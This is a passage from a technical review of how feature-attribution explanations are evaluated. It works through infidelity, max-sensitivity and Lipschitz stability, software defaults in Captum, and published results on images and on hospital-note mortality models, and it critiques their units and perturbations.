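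With a single fixed baseline, zero infidelity is equivalent to completeness, which requires the contributions to add up to the total drop. This is a weak requirement, which both (1, 0) and (5, −4) meet for ab. There is no unique best attribution because M has no inverse. To choose one, Yeh and colleagues either add a small number to M's diagonal or use a pseudo-inverse, which picks the solution with the smallest norm, here (1/2, 1/2). A noisy baseline also makes the best attribution unique. If each feature's baseline is zero plus noise with standard deviation σ, the best attribution for ab assigns each feature 1 / (2 + σ²), or about 0.44 when σ is 0.5.

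These results mean that a low infidelity may show only that a method's assumptions match the perturbations in the test. Yeh and colleagues confirmed that SHAP gets the lowest infidelity when the perturbations follow SHAP's distribution. Later studies use different perturbations. *FRInGe* (2026) adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each image 50 times, whereas *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) replaces square patches with random values and interprets its scores as specific to that procedure. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) similarly finds that when tests delete or insert the most important pixels first, the ranking of methods depends heavily on what replaces the missing pixels.

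Small perturbations favor gradients. Yeh and colleagues show that if the score's curvature (how fast its slope changes) is at most L, the gradient's infidelity is at most L²/2 times the average fourth power of the perturbation's length. Halving the perturbation therefore divides this bound by 16, while the infidelity of an attribution with the wrong slopes falls only by a factor of about 4.

### Rescaling and software defaults

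Attribution methods produce numbers on different scales, so Yeh and colleagues rescaled every attribution before computing the infidelities in their experiments. Captum's *Metrics*, the documentation for part of a software library that explains PyTorch models, gives the formula. It multiplies the predicted drops by

β = the average of (predicted drop × actual drop) / the average of (predicted drop)²

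which is the factor that makes infidelity as low as possible. For ab with three equally likely removals, β is 2/3 for the gradient, 4/3 for Shapley values and 1 for the best attribution. All three become (2/3, 2/3) and tie at 1/9. Rescaled infidelity thus compares only the pattern of an attribution, which brings back much of the tolerance of Ancona and colleagues' correlation.

Rescaled infidelity also ignores the overall sign of an attribution. The attribution (−1, −1) indicates that both features lower the score, but its β is −2/3, so its infidelity is also 1/9. Captum's code allows negative scaling factors. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* uses rescaling so that infidelity reflects an attribution's direction rather than its size, but with this formula, an attribution in exactly the opposite direction has the same infidelity.

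Rescaling also puts an upper limit on infidelity. Multiplying any attribution by zero gives an all-zero attribution, which predicts no change, so its infidelity is the average squared drop in the score. Since β is the best possible factor, no attribution rescaled by β can have higher infidelity than this. In the ab example the limit is 1.

Captum leaves rescaling off by default, so its scores differ from the published ones unless the user turns rescaling on. The correct calculation also depends on whether an attribution consists of slopes or contributions. For contributions, Captum can divide each change by the feature's distance from the baseline, so that removing a feature completely counts as 1. Without this division, infidelity would treat contributions as slopes, and the predicted drop would be wrong.

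The division works for removals but can fail for noise. The distance between a black pixel and a black baseline is 0, so Captum divides by 1 instead. Many contribution methods give such a pixel a value of 0, which predicts that brightening it will have no effect. On images of digits, where most pixels are black, using random noise would therefore raise the infidelity of contributions that correctly describe the effect of removing pixels.

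Captum lets the user choose the perturbation, but the example in its documentation adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.003. BEExAI, a package for evaluating explanations, uses the same value by default. For the function ab at (1, 1), noise this small gives the gradient an infidelity of about 8 × 10⁻¹¹ and Shapley values about 4.5 × 10⁻⁶, roughly 55,000 times more. With this setting, infidelity in effect measures how close an attribution is to the gradient.

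The number of perturbations also varies. Captum uses 10 by default, while Yeh and colleagues used 1,000 in their experiments. Quantus, another evaluation library, also uses 10, but it accepts only images and blacks out small squares instead of adding noise.

### Max-sensitivity

Yeh and colleagues pair infidelity with a stability measure of their own, max-sensitivity:

max-sensitivity = the maximum of ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ over all y within r of x

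Max-sensitivity is the local Lipschitz estimate without the division by distance. If the Lipschitz ratio is at most L within radius r, the attribution changes by at most L × r. A low Lipschitz ratio therefore guarantees a low max-sensitivity, but the reverse does not hold.

The function max(0, x), a basic component of many neural networks, has a slope of 0 below zero and 1 above it. As with the earlier score that went flat at 1, the ratio has no upper limit near the bend. It can reach almost 100 at x = 0.01 and almost 10,000 at x = 0.0001. With a radius of 0.1, max-sensitivity is 1 at both points, but it depends on the radius. At x = 0.2, it is 0 with a radius of 0.1 and 1 with a radius of 0.3.

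According to Yeh and colleagues, max-sensitivity's main attraction is that random sampling can estimate it reliably. A conference reviewer doubted that this was an advantage over other stability measures. It is an advantage for max(0, x). At x = 0.0001, about half of all random points within 0.1 lie below zero, so a handful of draws will almost certainly find the maximum change of 1. The largest ratio occurs only just below zero, so 50 draws would typically find a ratio of a few hundred instead of nearly 10,000. In an image with thousands of pixels, though, 50 random points can easily miss the worst direction under either measure.

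Yeh and colleagues also prove that stability and faithfulness are connected. If an attribution's predictions change much more between nearby inputs than the model's output does, its infidelity must be high at one of those inputs. For example, if the model is max(0, x) and the perturbation subtracts 1, the slope of 0 just below zero correctly predicts no drop, but the slope of 1 just above zero predicts a drop of 1 when the output falls by almost nothing. Both slopes are correct for tiny changes, but they cannot both predict the effect of a large one. The same could apply to Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's two saliency maps of the dog. If blacking out a patch has the same effect on both photographs but the maps predict different effects, at least one map is wrong about the patch.

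### What smoothing does to each score

Yeh and colleagues prove two theorems about averaging attributions over a neighborhood, as SmoothGrad does. The first states that the max-sensitivity of the smoothed attribution at x is at most the average max-sensitivity of the original attribution over the same neighborhood. For example, take the slope of max(0, x) as the attribution, with a max-sensitivity radius of 0.1. At x = 0, the original max-sensitivity is 1. Averaging the slope over all points within 1 of x gives 0.50 at x = 0 and 0.55 at x = 0.1, so the smoothed max-sensitivity at x = 0 is 0.05. The theorem's limit is 0.1, because the original max-sensitivity is 1 in the tenth of the neighborhood that lies within 0.1 of the bend and 0 elsewhere.

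The second theorem concerns infidelity. It states that

infidelity of the smoothed attribution ≤ C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁) × the average infidelity of the original over the neighborhood

The constant C₁ compares how much the model's response to a perturbation varies across the neighborhood with how badly the neighbors' attributions predict the response at x. It is small when the response varies little across the neighborhood but the attributions vary a lot. The constant C₂ measures how far the neighbors' errors fail to cancel out. It is 1 if all the errors are the same and close to 0 if half are too high and half are too low by similar amounts.

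The condition printed in the conference proceedings, C₁ ≤ 1/√2 (about 0.71), must be a mistake. With C₁ = 0.5, the factor 1 − 2√C₁ is about −0.41, which would make the upper bound on infidelity negative, but an average of squares can't be negative. The proof works only if C₁ is below 1/4. Smoothing is then guaranteed to bring infidelity below the neighborhood average if C₂ is also less than 1 − 2√C₁. With C₁ = 0.04, for example, C₂ must be under 0.6.

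The reviewer also asked whether anyone could estimate the two constants in practice. Yeh and colleagues report no values for them, so the theorem explains how smoothing can help but doesn't show that it will for a particular network.

To show the mechanism, they use a toy example that divides the plane into narrow stripes. The score depends only on a in one stripe and only on b in the next, and overall it stays close to the average of the two. At (20, 11.9) the score is 16 and the gradient is (1, 0), which suggests that b has no effect. But raising b to 15.9 increases the score to 18. Averaging the gradients over a very large region gives about (0.5, 0.5), which correctly predicts the increase of 2 and barely changes from one stripe to the next.

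Too much smoothing increases infidelity. When Yeh and colleagues raised the smoothing radius from 0.1 to 2.0 on images of digits, sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell at first and then rose. The reviewer judged from their chart that a radius of about 1 would have been best. The main experiments used 0.2, so their results may understate how well SmoothGrad can do.

### The 2019 image results

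Yeh and colleagues tested the methods on MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 (small color photographs in ten classes), and the larger photographs of ImageNet, averaging each score over 50 images. The methods included guided backpropagation, a variant of gradient saliency that discards negative signals as it works back through the network. They also computed two best attributions by least squares from 20,000 random perturbations, one for noisy baselines and one for square patches.

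The table shows the results for contributions, with square patches as the perturbation. Each cell gives max-sensitivity followed by infidelity, and lower is better for both.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.56 / 2.38 | 1.15 / 15.99 | 1.16 / 0.25 |
| The same, smoothed | 0.28 / 1.89 | 1.15 / 13.94 | 0.59 / 0.24 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.47 / 1.88 | 1.08 / 16.03 | 0.93 / 0.24 |
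| The same, smoothed | 0.26 / 1.72 | 0.90 / 15.90 | 0.48 / 0.23 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 / 2.38 | 1.18 / 15.99 | 1.09 / 0.15 |
| The same, smoothed | 0.29 / 1.88 | 1.15 / 13.93 | 0.41 / 0.15 |
| SHAP | 0.35 / 1.20 | 0.93 / 5.78 | not reported |
| Best for square patches | 0.24 / 0.46 | 0.99 / 2.27 | 1.33 / 0.04 |

The square-patch attribution has the lowest infidelity on all three datasets. Yeh and colleagues expected this, because they had optimized it for the same perturbation used to score it. A fairer test would have used a perturbation that none of the methods was designed for.

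On ImageNet the square-patch attribution has the best infidelity of any method but the worst max-sensitivity, at 1.33. Yeh and colleagues scaled attributions to a length of 1 before measuring sensitivity, so the largest change was a third bigger than the attribution. Sampling noise may be partly responsible. To save memory, they treated each block of 2 by 2 pixels as a single feature, which would leave about 12,500 features in a photograph of the usual 224 by 224 pixels. Estimating that many numbers from 20,000 random squares is imprecise, and if the squares were redrawn for each altered photograph, the attribution would have changed even without the alteration.

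Yeh and colleagues state that smoothing improved both sensitivity and infidelity for every method and dataset, but the table shows two ties, in the sensitivity of gradient times input on CIFAR-10 and the infidelity of guided backpropagation on ImageNet. Sensitivity often fell by half or more, but infidelity on ImageNet fell by 0.01 at most.

On CIFAR-10, gradient times input, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation have infidelities between 15.99 and 16.03. Rescaling prevents any attribution from doing worse than an all-zero map, whose infidelity is the average squared drop in the model's output, so that average must be at least about 16. Yeh and colleagues don't report it, but three methods with nearly the same infidelity may all be close to this ceiling. If so, their attributions contained almost no information about what removing a square would do, which the ranking doesn't show.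 With an average squared drop this large, the CIFAR-10 outputs cannot be probabilities, since a squared change in probability is never more than 1. The much lower infidelities on ImageNet may therefore reflect only a different scale of output.

Yeh and colleagues evaluated slopes only on MNIST with the noisy baseline. Smoothing reduced the gradient's infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84 and its max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23. The best attribution for noisy baselines had a lower infidelity than the smoothed gradient, at 0.51, but was less stable, with a max-sensitivity of 0.35. It also highlighted black pixels above a handwritten 6 that would raise the score if they were brighter. Contributions measured from a black baseline cannot show this, because those pixels already match the baseline.

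Another experiment changed the network instead of the explanation. Adversarial training makes a network more resistant to small input changes designed to fool it, and Yeh and colleagues argue that it also reduces the network's curvature, which should make gradients more stable and more faithful. On MNIST, the infidelity of gradient times input was 2.42 on an ordinary network and 0.36 on an adversarially trained one, and that of the square-patch attribution fell from 0.46 to 0.06. Part of this improvement may be automatic, because every attribution's errors shrink when removing pixels changes the network's score less. The sensitivities are also hard to interpret. Gradient times input has a max-sensitivity of 2.32 on the ordinary network here but 0.56 in the main results, while SHAP and the square-patch attribution have the same values in both. Yeh and colleagues do not explain the difference.

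### Explaining a randomized network

Besides running a study with 16 people, Yeh and colleagues looked for outside evidence that low infidelity means faithfulness. They replaced the weights in the last layer of a trained ResNet-50 with random numbers and computed explanation maps for the original and randomized networks. An explanation that depends on what the network has learned should change. They compared the two maps by rank correlation, which is 1 if the maps rank the pixels in the same order and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

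| Explanation | Correlation, signed values | Correlation, absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| Gradient, smoothed | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| Integrated gradients, smoothed | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Best for square patches | 0.13 | 0.28 |

With signed values, every method's attributions changed enough to pass. With absolute values, which show how strongly a pixel matters but not in which direction, the square-patch attribution changed by far the most. Yeh and colleagues take this as evidence that explanations with low infidelity are faithful.

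The support is limited, because a pure noise explanation would have a correlation near zero and do even better. The square-patch attribution was the least stable method on ImageNet, so its map might have changed considerably even if the network had not. Comparing two maps of the same photograph from the same network would have shown how much of the difference came from the randomized layer. Sarpong and Commey similarly consider randomization checks necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be uninformative.

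The check does not include guided backpropagation. In the earlier experiments that Sarpong and Commey review, guided backpropagation failed when researchers randomized the network, while gradient times input and integrated gradients passed. Yet it had lower infidelity on ImageNet (0.15) than gradient times input (0.25) or integrated gradients (0.24). A method can therefore predict the effect of removing squares better than other methods do and still produce maps that depend too little on what the network has learned.

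## Both measures applied to hospital notes

In 2021, Naylor and colleagues applied both measures to explanations of models that read a hospital note and predict whether the patient will die in the hospital. They wanted to score the explanations of very different models on the same scales, so that a hospital could weigh a model's accuracy against the quality of its explanations.

### The notes and the models

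The notes come from MIMIC-III, a database of anonymized intensive-care records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Naylor and colleagues used a version from an existing benchmark, which cuts the discharge summaries down to what doctors knew at admission. The full summaries would reveal the outcome. According to the description of their released code, mnaylor5's *quantifying-explainability*, the notes average 397 words and the death rate is 10.5%.

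They scored explanations of four models, three of which take TF-IDF lists as input. Logistic regression multiplies each word's TF-IDF weight by a coefficient, adds up the products and converts the total to a probability. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) also adds up one term per word, but it looks up each term in a table, so the term changes in steps as the word's weight rises. It can also include terms for pairs of words. The other two models were a random forest and BigBird, a language model for long texts that takes embeddings as input.

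Logistic regression and the EBM are transparent, so anyone can read off exactly what each word added to the total. Naylor and colleagues scored these true explanations alongside the ones from LIME and SHAP. For the forest they used only SHAP, and for BigBird they used gradient saliency and integrated gradients.

Their measure of accuracy was AUC, the percentage chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who died than to a random survivor, so guessing gives 50. Other transparent models performed poorly with so many words. A set of 50 simple rules reached 73.49, a decision tree from a search method called DL8.5 reached only 51.02, and three more methods did not finish in a reasonable time.

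### Swapping words for their neighbors

The local Lipschitz estimate compares an input with others close to it, so Naylor and colleagues needed a way to make notes that are close to a given note. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Go through the note one token at a time. A token is a whole word for the simpler models and often a piece of a word for BigBird.
2. With probability 0.1, replace the token with a random choice from its 10 nearest neighbors. Otherwise keep it.
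3. Convert the altered note to numbers, and discard it if it is more than 0.25 away from the original.
4. Compute new attributions, and divide the change in the attributions by the change in the numbers.
5. Report the largest ratio among the altered notes.

For the simpler models, Naylor and colleagues found the neighbors using word2vec, which they trained on the hospital notes. Word2vec gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. For BigBird, they used the distances between the model's own embeddings. They ran the procedure on 35 notes, with 15 altered versions of each.

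In a note of average length, the procedure replaces about 40 words without checking that each new word means the same as the old one. A word's neighbors can include its opposite, as with "left" and "right" or "increased" and "decreased". If one in ten of each word's neighbors were an opposite, an altered note would contain about four reversals on average, and fewer than 2% of altered notes would contain none. An explanation should change when "increased" becomes "decreased", but the estimate counts that change as instability.

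BigBird has a further problem because it splits many medical words. In the note that Naylor and colleagues print, it splits "intubated" into the tokens "in", "tub" and "ated", and "Coumadin", a blood thinner, into "Co", "um" and "adin". The procedure can replace "tub" alone, leaving a string that is not a word.

Replacing words with their nearest neighbors can also change numbers. The same note records a score of 5 on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which runs from 3 (deep coma) to 15 (fully alert). A number's nearest neighbors are likely to include other numbers, so BigBird may receive a note about a patient in a different condition. Swapping one number for another would not change the input to logistic regression, which uses a single placeholder for every number. The procedure can therefore be a harsher test for BigBird than for logistic regression.

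### One radius for two kinds of numbers

Naylor and colleagues introduced word swapping because no single radius suits both TF-IDF lists and embeddings. But they then used a radius of 0.25 to discard distant notes, and did not mention a separate value for BigBird.

The radius has very different effects on the two representations. Software usually scales a TF-IDF list to a length of 1. If a note has 200 different words with equal weights, each weight is about 0.07. Swapping m of these words for words not already in the note empties m slots and fills m others, so the distance is

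√(2m / 200)

Six swaps give a distance of 0.24 and seven give 0.26, so the radius allows at most six. A replacement probability of 0.1 would produce about 20 swaps and a distance of 0.45. Real distances are probably smaller, because the most common words have low weights, but the radius may still exclude a large share of the altered notes. Naylor and colleagues do not report how many it excluded.

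If m tokens in a note are swapped and each swap moves a token's embedding by a distance d, the note moves by a total of d√m. In a note of 500 tokens, about 50 would change, and the note would stay within the radius of 0.25 only if each embedding moved by less than 0.035 on average. If each token's nearest neighbor were 0.5 away, even one swap would put the note outside the radius.

The distance also affects the ratio. Suppose one swap changes the attributions by 0.1 for both models. If the two versions of the note are 0.1 apart as TF-IDF lists and 0.5 apart as embeddings, the ratios are 1 and 0.2, even though the edit and the size of the change in attributions are the same. This example favors BigBird, but a model with smaller embeddings would have a higher ratio.

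### Noise for infidelity

Infidelity needs no radius, but it subtracts the perturbation from the input, so both must be numeric. Naylor and colleagues considered this a drawback for text and used Gaussian noise instead of word swaps. They added the noise to the TF-IDF weights or the embeddings and scored 100 notes.

Word swaps would have worked here too. The difference between the numbers representing the original and altered notes is a valid perturbation, and each swap replaces one token with another, so the two sequences of embeddings have the same length. Infidelity would then have measured whether the attributions predict the effect of changing words. With noise, it measures whether they predict the effect of giving small positive or negative weights to thousands of words that the note does not contain.

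The size of the noise matters greatly for models whose output jumps at thresholds. Naylor and colleagues set its standard deviation in proportion to the numbers in each representation, but they do not state the value. mnaylor5 lists some of the 50 simple rules, one of which depends on whether the TF-IDF weight of "intub", the stem of "intubated", is above 0.0162. The weight is 0 in a note without that word. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, the value that *FRInGe* uses for images, would push it over the threshold in about 21% of draws, and the model would treat those copies as if the note mentioned intubation. With a standard deviation of 0.003, as in Captum's example, this would happen about once in 30 million draws. Random forests and EBMs also have thresholds, so they too could look erratic with the larger noise and almost flat with the smaller.

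### The results

The table gives the scores for every combination that Naylor and colleagues tested. Lower is better for infidelity and for the local Lipschitz estimate.

| Model | Explanation | AUC | Infidelity | Local Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigBird | Integrated gradients | 83.59 | 0.0344 | 21.5 |
| BigBird | Gradient saliency | 83.59 | 0.0643 | 32.8 |
| Logistic regression | LIME | 81.07 | 0.00195 | 1.08 |
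| Logistic regression | SHAP | 81.07 | 0.00184 | 0.41 |
| Logistic regression | True explanation | 81.07 | 0.00192 | 1.84 |
| Random forest | SHAP | 79.30 | 0.00061 | 0.11 |
| EBM | LIME | 76.50 | 0.00348 | 0.67 |
| EBM | SHAP | 76.50 | 0.00333 | 0.40 |
| EBM | True explanation | 76.50 | 0.00359 | 2.10 |

BigBird was the most accurate model, but its explanations scored worst. Naylor and colleagues conclude that logistic regression is somewhat less accurate, here by about 2.5 points of AUC, but has substantially better explanations. They interpret BigBird's higher infidelity as a sign that the features its explanations identify have less impact on the output. But infidelity measures the error in the predicted change in output, not the size of the change, and that error can be large precisely because the output changes a lot.

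### Why the true explanations did not win

The EBM's true explanation had higher infidelity than both LIME and SHAP, while logistic regression's true explanation fell between LIME and SHAP. Naylor and colleagues call this counterintuitive and suggest that researchers look for better ways to apply infidelity to text. A likely cause is that they treated contributions as slopes when scoring them.

In the toy model f = 2a + b, this mistake halves the predicted effect of raising a. A transparent model's true explanation is also a list of contributions, so the mistake would affect it similarly.

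The released code is consistent with this account but does not prove it. According to mnaylor5, the infidelity calculation uses Captum, which cannot detect whether the attributions it receives are slopes. *Captum*, the 2020 paper on the library, describes the formula as one for slopes, and a user whose attributions are contributions has to divide each change by the feature's value first. Naylor and colleagues describe adding plain Gaussian noise and do not mention this division.

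The true explanations may also be in different units from those of LIME and SHAP. In *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021) point out that a logistic regression's log-odds split into a sum of one term per feature, but its probability does not. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of death to the probability of survival, and each feature adds its coefficient times its value. The EBM's local explanations also list amounts of log-odds, which the model converts to a probability only at the end, according to *EBM Internals*, a guide from InterpretML, the library that Naylor and colleagues used for their true explanations. LIME and SHAP normally explain the probability itself.

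This example shows the effect of each mistake. Suppose logistic regression gives a patient a 10% risk of death, and one word in the note has a coefficient of 4 and a TF-IDF weight of 0.05. Noise raises the weight by 0.01, which raises the probability by 0.0037. The table shows the change predicted from each of four attributions for the word when it is treated as a slope of the probability.

| What the attribution measures | Attribution | Predicted rise |
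|---|---|---|
| Slope of the probability | 0.36 | 0.0036 |
| Contribution to the probability | 0.017 | 0.00017 |
| Slope of the log-odds | 4 | 0.04 |
| Contribution to the log-odds | 0.2 | 0.002 |

The contribution to the probability, which SHAP estimates, predicts about a twentieth of the actual rise. The slope of the log-odds predicts about 11 times the actual rise. The contribution to the log-odds, which the true explanation lists, combines both errors, but they partly cancel, so it predicts a little over half of the rise. The ranking of the methods could therefore depend on the sizes of the TF-IDF weights and the probabilities.

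Words that are missing from the note cause an even larger error, much as black pixels do on images of digits. The true explanation of a logistic regression gives these words an attribution of zero, but adding noise to their weights changes the model's output. Suppose the vocabulary has 5,000 words with equally steep slopes, and a note contains 200 of them. An attribution that was correct for those 200 words and zero for the rest would still have 96% of the infidelity of an attribution that was zero everywhere. Captum's division does not help here either. SHAP's code for linear models measures each word's weight relative to its average, so a missing word gets a small value with the opposite sign to its slope instead of zero.

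The scores fit this explanation. LIME's list of important terms barely overlapped with the true list in the one note illustrated, yet LIME's infidelity for logistic regression is within 2% of the true explanation's. All three infidelities for that model are within 6% of each other, as expected if missing words accounted for most of the error.

The gap between SHAP and the true explanation was 4% for logistic regression and 8% for the EBM. Gaps this small could also be due to chance. With Captum's default of 10 draws for each of 100 notes, random variation would move each average by about 4% or 5%, assuming the changes in output are roughly normal and similar in size.

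Two further calculations could test the diagnosis. The first would score the slopes of logistic regression's probability, which equal each coefficient times p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. With small noise, their infidelity should be almost zero. The second would set the weights of random groups of words to zero and compare the true contributions with the drop in log-odds, which should give an infidelity of exactly zero. The EBM needs the second kind of test, because its terms change in steps and its slopes are zero almost everywhere. That test would also need a rule for dividing the terms for pairs of words, since Captum accepts only one attribution per feature.

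Matching the units would not make every method accurate. Rahnama and colleagues used LIME and SHAP to explain the log-odds directly and compared the results with the true contributions on 20 datasets. The agreement varied widely between datasets and models, and the rank correlation was sometimes negative.

The units may also explain why the true explanations were so unstable. Naylor and colleagues do not comment on this instability, but the true explanations had the highest local Lipschitz estimate for both transparent models, at 1.84 and 2.10, compared with about 0.4 for SHAP. A small change in probability corresponds to a change in log-odds at least four times as large, and 11 times as large when the probability is 10%. In the table, the true explanations' estimates are 4.5 and 5.2 times SHAP's, so if they were converted to probabilities, the true explanations might have been as stable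 as SHAP's.

BigBird's infidelities are puzzling for a different reason. Saliency's infidelity was almost twice that of integrated gradients, even though saliency gives slopes, which predict the effect of sufficiently small noise better than any other attribution. Either the noise was too large for the slopes to remain accurate, or the calculation did not use the plain slopes. Noise can easily be too large here. A note of 500 tokens with 768 numbers each has 384,000 entries, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 per entry has a total length of about 12.

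### Comparing different models

Naylor and colleagues hoped to answer questions such as how much better SHAP explains a random forest than saliency explains a language model. Such questions can't be answered from raw scores, because the explanation is only one of several differences between the two cases.

Infidelity also depends on the range of the model's output. If BigBird's scores were log-odds and logistic regression's were probabilities, the same small change in a 10% risk would be about 11 times as large for BigBird, and about 120 times as large once squared, as infidelity requires. BigBird's infidelities are 19 and 35 times that of logistic regression with SHAP, so a difference in units could more than account for the gap. Naylor and colleagues do not say which kind of output they used for each model.

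The noise vectors also differ in length. With the same standard deviation per entry, the vector for the 384,000 numbers in the BigBird example is almost nine times as long as the vector for a TF-IDF list of 5,000 numbers. Adjusting the standard deviation to the representation may reduce this difference, but it does not guarantee equally serious changes to the two models' inputs.

A model can also score well on both measures because its output barely changes when its input does. Suppose a model gives every patient a 10% risk. Its AUC is 50, no better than chance, but an explanation that assigns zero to every word has an infidelity of 0 and a local Lipschitz estimate of 0. Those scores are better than any in the table. The random forest, which did best on both measures, may have scored well partly for the same reason. Its infidelity of 0.00061 could mean that SHAP predicted the changes in its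 output well or that its output barely changed.

Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) give a similar warning in *Robust Infidelity* about a related test, which hides the most important words one after another and measures the change in the prediction. They argue that the test measures how sensitive a model is to hidden words, and can mislead people who use it to compare how interpretable text classifiers are.

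Rescaling the attributions does not solve the problem either. According to *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022), the scaling factor β makes infidelities comparable between explanation methods. But it does not affect how much the model's output changes, so a flat model still scores better on infidelity.

### The all-zero explanation as a yardstick

The infidelity of an all-zero explanation is the average squared change in the model's output, which makes it a natural yardstick. With Δ for the actual change, as before, the relative infidelity of an attribution φ is

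relative infidelity = the average of (I · φ − Δ)² / the average of Δ²

A value of 0 means the attribution predicts every change exactly, and 1 means it does no better than the all-zero explanation. The value can exceed 1, in which case a user would predict the output more accurately by ignoring the attribution.

In the toy model f = 2a + b, equal and independent noise on both features gives the slopes a relative infidelity of 0. The contributions (1, 0.2), used as slopes, get

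[(2 − 1)² + (1 − 0.2)²] / (2² + 1²) = 1.64 / 5 = 0.33

The size of the noise cancels out here because the model is linear. The scale of the output cancels out for any model because it affects the numerator and denominator equally.

Two invented models show how the yardstick can reverse a ranking:

| Model | Infidelity | All-zero infidelity | Relative infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly flat | 0.00009 | 0.0001 | 0.9 |
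| Responsive | 0.004 | 0.04 | 0.1 |

The nearly flat model's infidelity is about 44 times lower than the responsive model's, but its explanation removes only 10% of the squared error that the all-zero explanation would make, compared with 90% for the responsive model's explanation.

Existing software contains most of what this calculation needs. When an attribution is zero everywhere, the infidelity code in attribench, a library for evaluating attributions, sets the scaling factor to zero, so the infidelity equals the average squared change. BEExAI's infidelity calculation takes random attributions and a random reference model as inputs. Random attributions are less convenient for comparison than zeros because their infidelity depends on how large the random numbers are.

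Naylor and colleagues do not report the average squared change for any model. If it was about 0.002 for logistic regression, all three of that model's explanations had a relative infidelity above 0.9 and predicted almost nothing. If it was 0.02, their relative infidelity was about 0.1 and they predicted the changes well. The table fits either value, but the problem of missing words makes the lower one more likely.

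Relative infidelity still depends on the perturbation. An attribution may predict a model's response to tiny noise perfectly but its response to large noise badly, so two models are comparable only if their inputs change in comparable ways. Word swaps would help, because an experimenter could give every model the same altered notes. For a model whose output never changes, the relative infidelity is 0 divided by 0, which is appropriate because there is no change to explain. When the output changes very little on some notes, averaging the numerator and denominator separately over all notes before dividing is safer, because it keeps those notes from dominating the result.

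The all-zero explanation is not a useful baseline for the local Lipschitz estimate, because it always gets a perfect score. It is safer to compare methods that explain the same model in the same units, using the same altered notes. LIME and SHAP meet these conditions for logistic regression if both explained the probability and Naylor and colleagues used the same altered notes for each. LIME's estimate for that model is 1.08, well above SHAP's 0.41. Part of that difference may still come from LIME's random sampling, a problem that *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers* also raises for models that read discharge summaries.

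## Stability of text explanations when words are replaced

Naylor and colleagues measured the distance between two notes in TF-IDF weights or embeddings, so the same edit could be large for one model and small for another. Other researchers compare the texts directly, so they can use one definition of "nearby" for every model. They must decide which words can replace which, how many to replace, how to measure the distance between two texts, how to compare two explanations, and whether the prediction must stay the same.

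### What counts as a nearby text

| Choice | Option | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Nearest neighbors among embeddings | Can include opposites |
| | Synonyms from a list | Ignore the context |
| | Suggestions from a masked language model | Fit the context but can change the meaning |
| | A rewrite of the whole text | Old and new words no longer pair up |
| Number of edits | A fixed number of words | Affects short texts more |
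| | A fixed share of the words | Can round down to zero in short texts |
| Distance between texts | Number of words or characters changed | Ignores meaning |
| | Similarity according to a sentence encoder | Can miss a change in the facts |
| | Rise in perplexity | Measures fluency, not meaning |
| Comparison of explanations | Correlation over all words | Minor words can dominate |
| | Overlap of the top few words | Ignores order and all other words |
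| | Whether the top word changes | Unreliable when two words nearly tie |
| Prediction | Same class | The score can still change a lot |
| | Nearly the same score | Changes that cancel out go unnoticed |

A masked language model fills in blanks. For "The acting is ___" it might predict "superb", but "dreadful" fits the blank equally well. A sentence encoder turns a text into one vector, and the cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so it rises when an edit makes a sentence clumsy. An edit can also lower perplexity, which would make the distance negative.

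Counting edits doesn't require another model. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, describes the Levenshtein distance, which is the minimum number of characters to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. It is easy to compute but doesn't account for meaning. Changing "not" to "now" takes one edit and can reverse a sentence, while changing "press" to "hit" takes five and may leave its meaning intact.

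The review also covers classifiers whose scores change by at most a fixed amount K per edited character. Such a limit would make occlusion stable too, because each attribution is the difference between two scores. If each score changes by at most K per edit, the attribution changes by at most 2K per edit.

The correct explanation can change even when the score stays the same. In the film review from the beginning, "superb" contributed +0.45, "acting" +0.08 and "drags" −0.21. Suppose we replace "superb" with a synonym that contributes +0.30 and "drags" with one that contributes −0.06. The total is still 0.32 and the probability is still 0.82, but the second most influential word is now "acting" instead of "drags".

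Researchers can also report either the worst change they find or the typical change. *Transparent Neighborhood Approximation for Text Classifier Explanation* (2024) reports the typical change. It creates similar restaurant reviews by swapping adjectives such as "delicious" and "amazing", or nouns such as "soup" and "pizza", and calculates the standard deviation of the attributions. For adjectives, attributions from a method called ABELE varied less than LIME's in absolute terms, but more relative to their average. ABELE's standard deviation was 0.062, or 45% of its average attribution of 0.139. LIME's was 0.109, or 25% of its average of 0.441.

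### Synonym swaps and rank correlation

Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, looked for the worst case. Their stability score compares the ranking of the words in a text with the ranking after synonym swaps:

stability(x) = the lowest rank correlation found between the attributions for x and for x′

The altered text x′ can differ from x in at most four words, and its model score must stay within 0.1 of the original for BERT and 0.2 for a BiLSTM. BERT was then a standard language model for classification, and a BiLSTM is an older kind of network that reads text in both directions. A stability of 1 means the order never changed, so higher is better, unlike with the local Lipschitz estimate.

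The synonyms came from word embeddings, with antonyms filtered out. Yin and colleagues tested 200 texts each from SST-2 (sentences from film reviews), Yelp (customer reviews) and AG News (news articles). The table gives some of their results for BERT. Comprehensiveness measures how far the model's score falls when the top-rated words are deleted, and higher is better.

| Method | Comprehensiveness, Yelp | Stability, Yelp | Stability, AG News | Stability, SST-2 |
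|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.511 | 0.002 | 0.115 | 0.458 |
| Occlusion | 0.480 | 0.662 | 0.609 | 0.604 |
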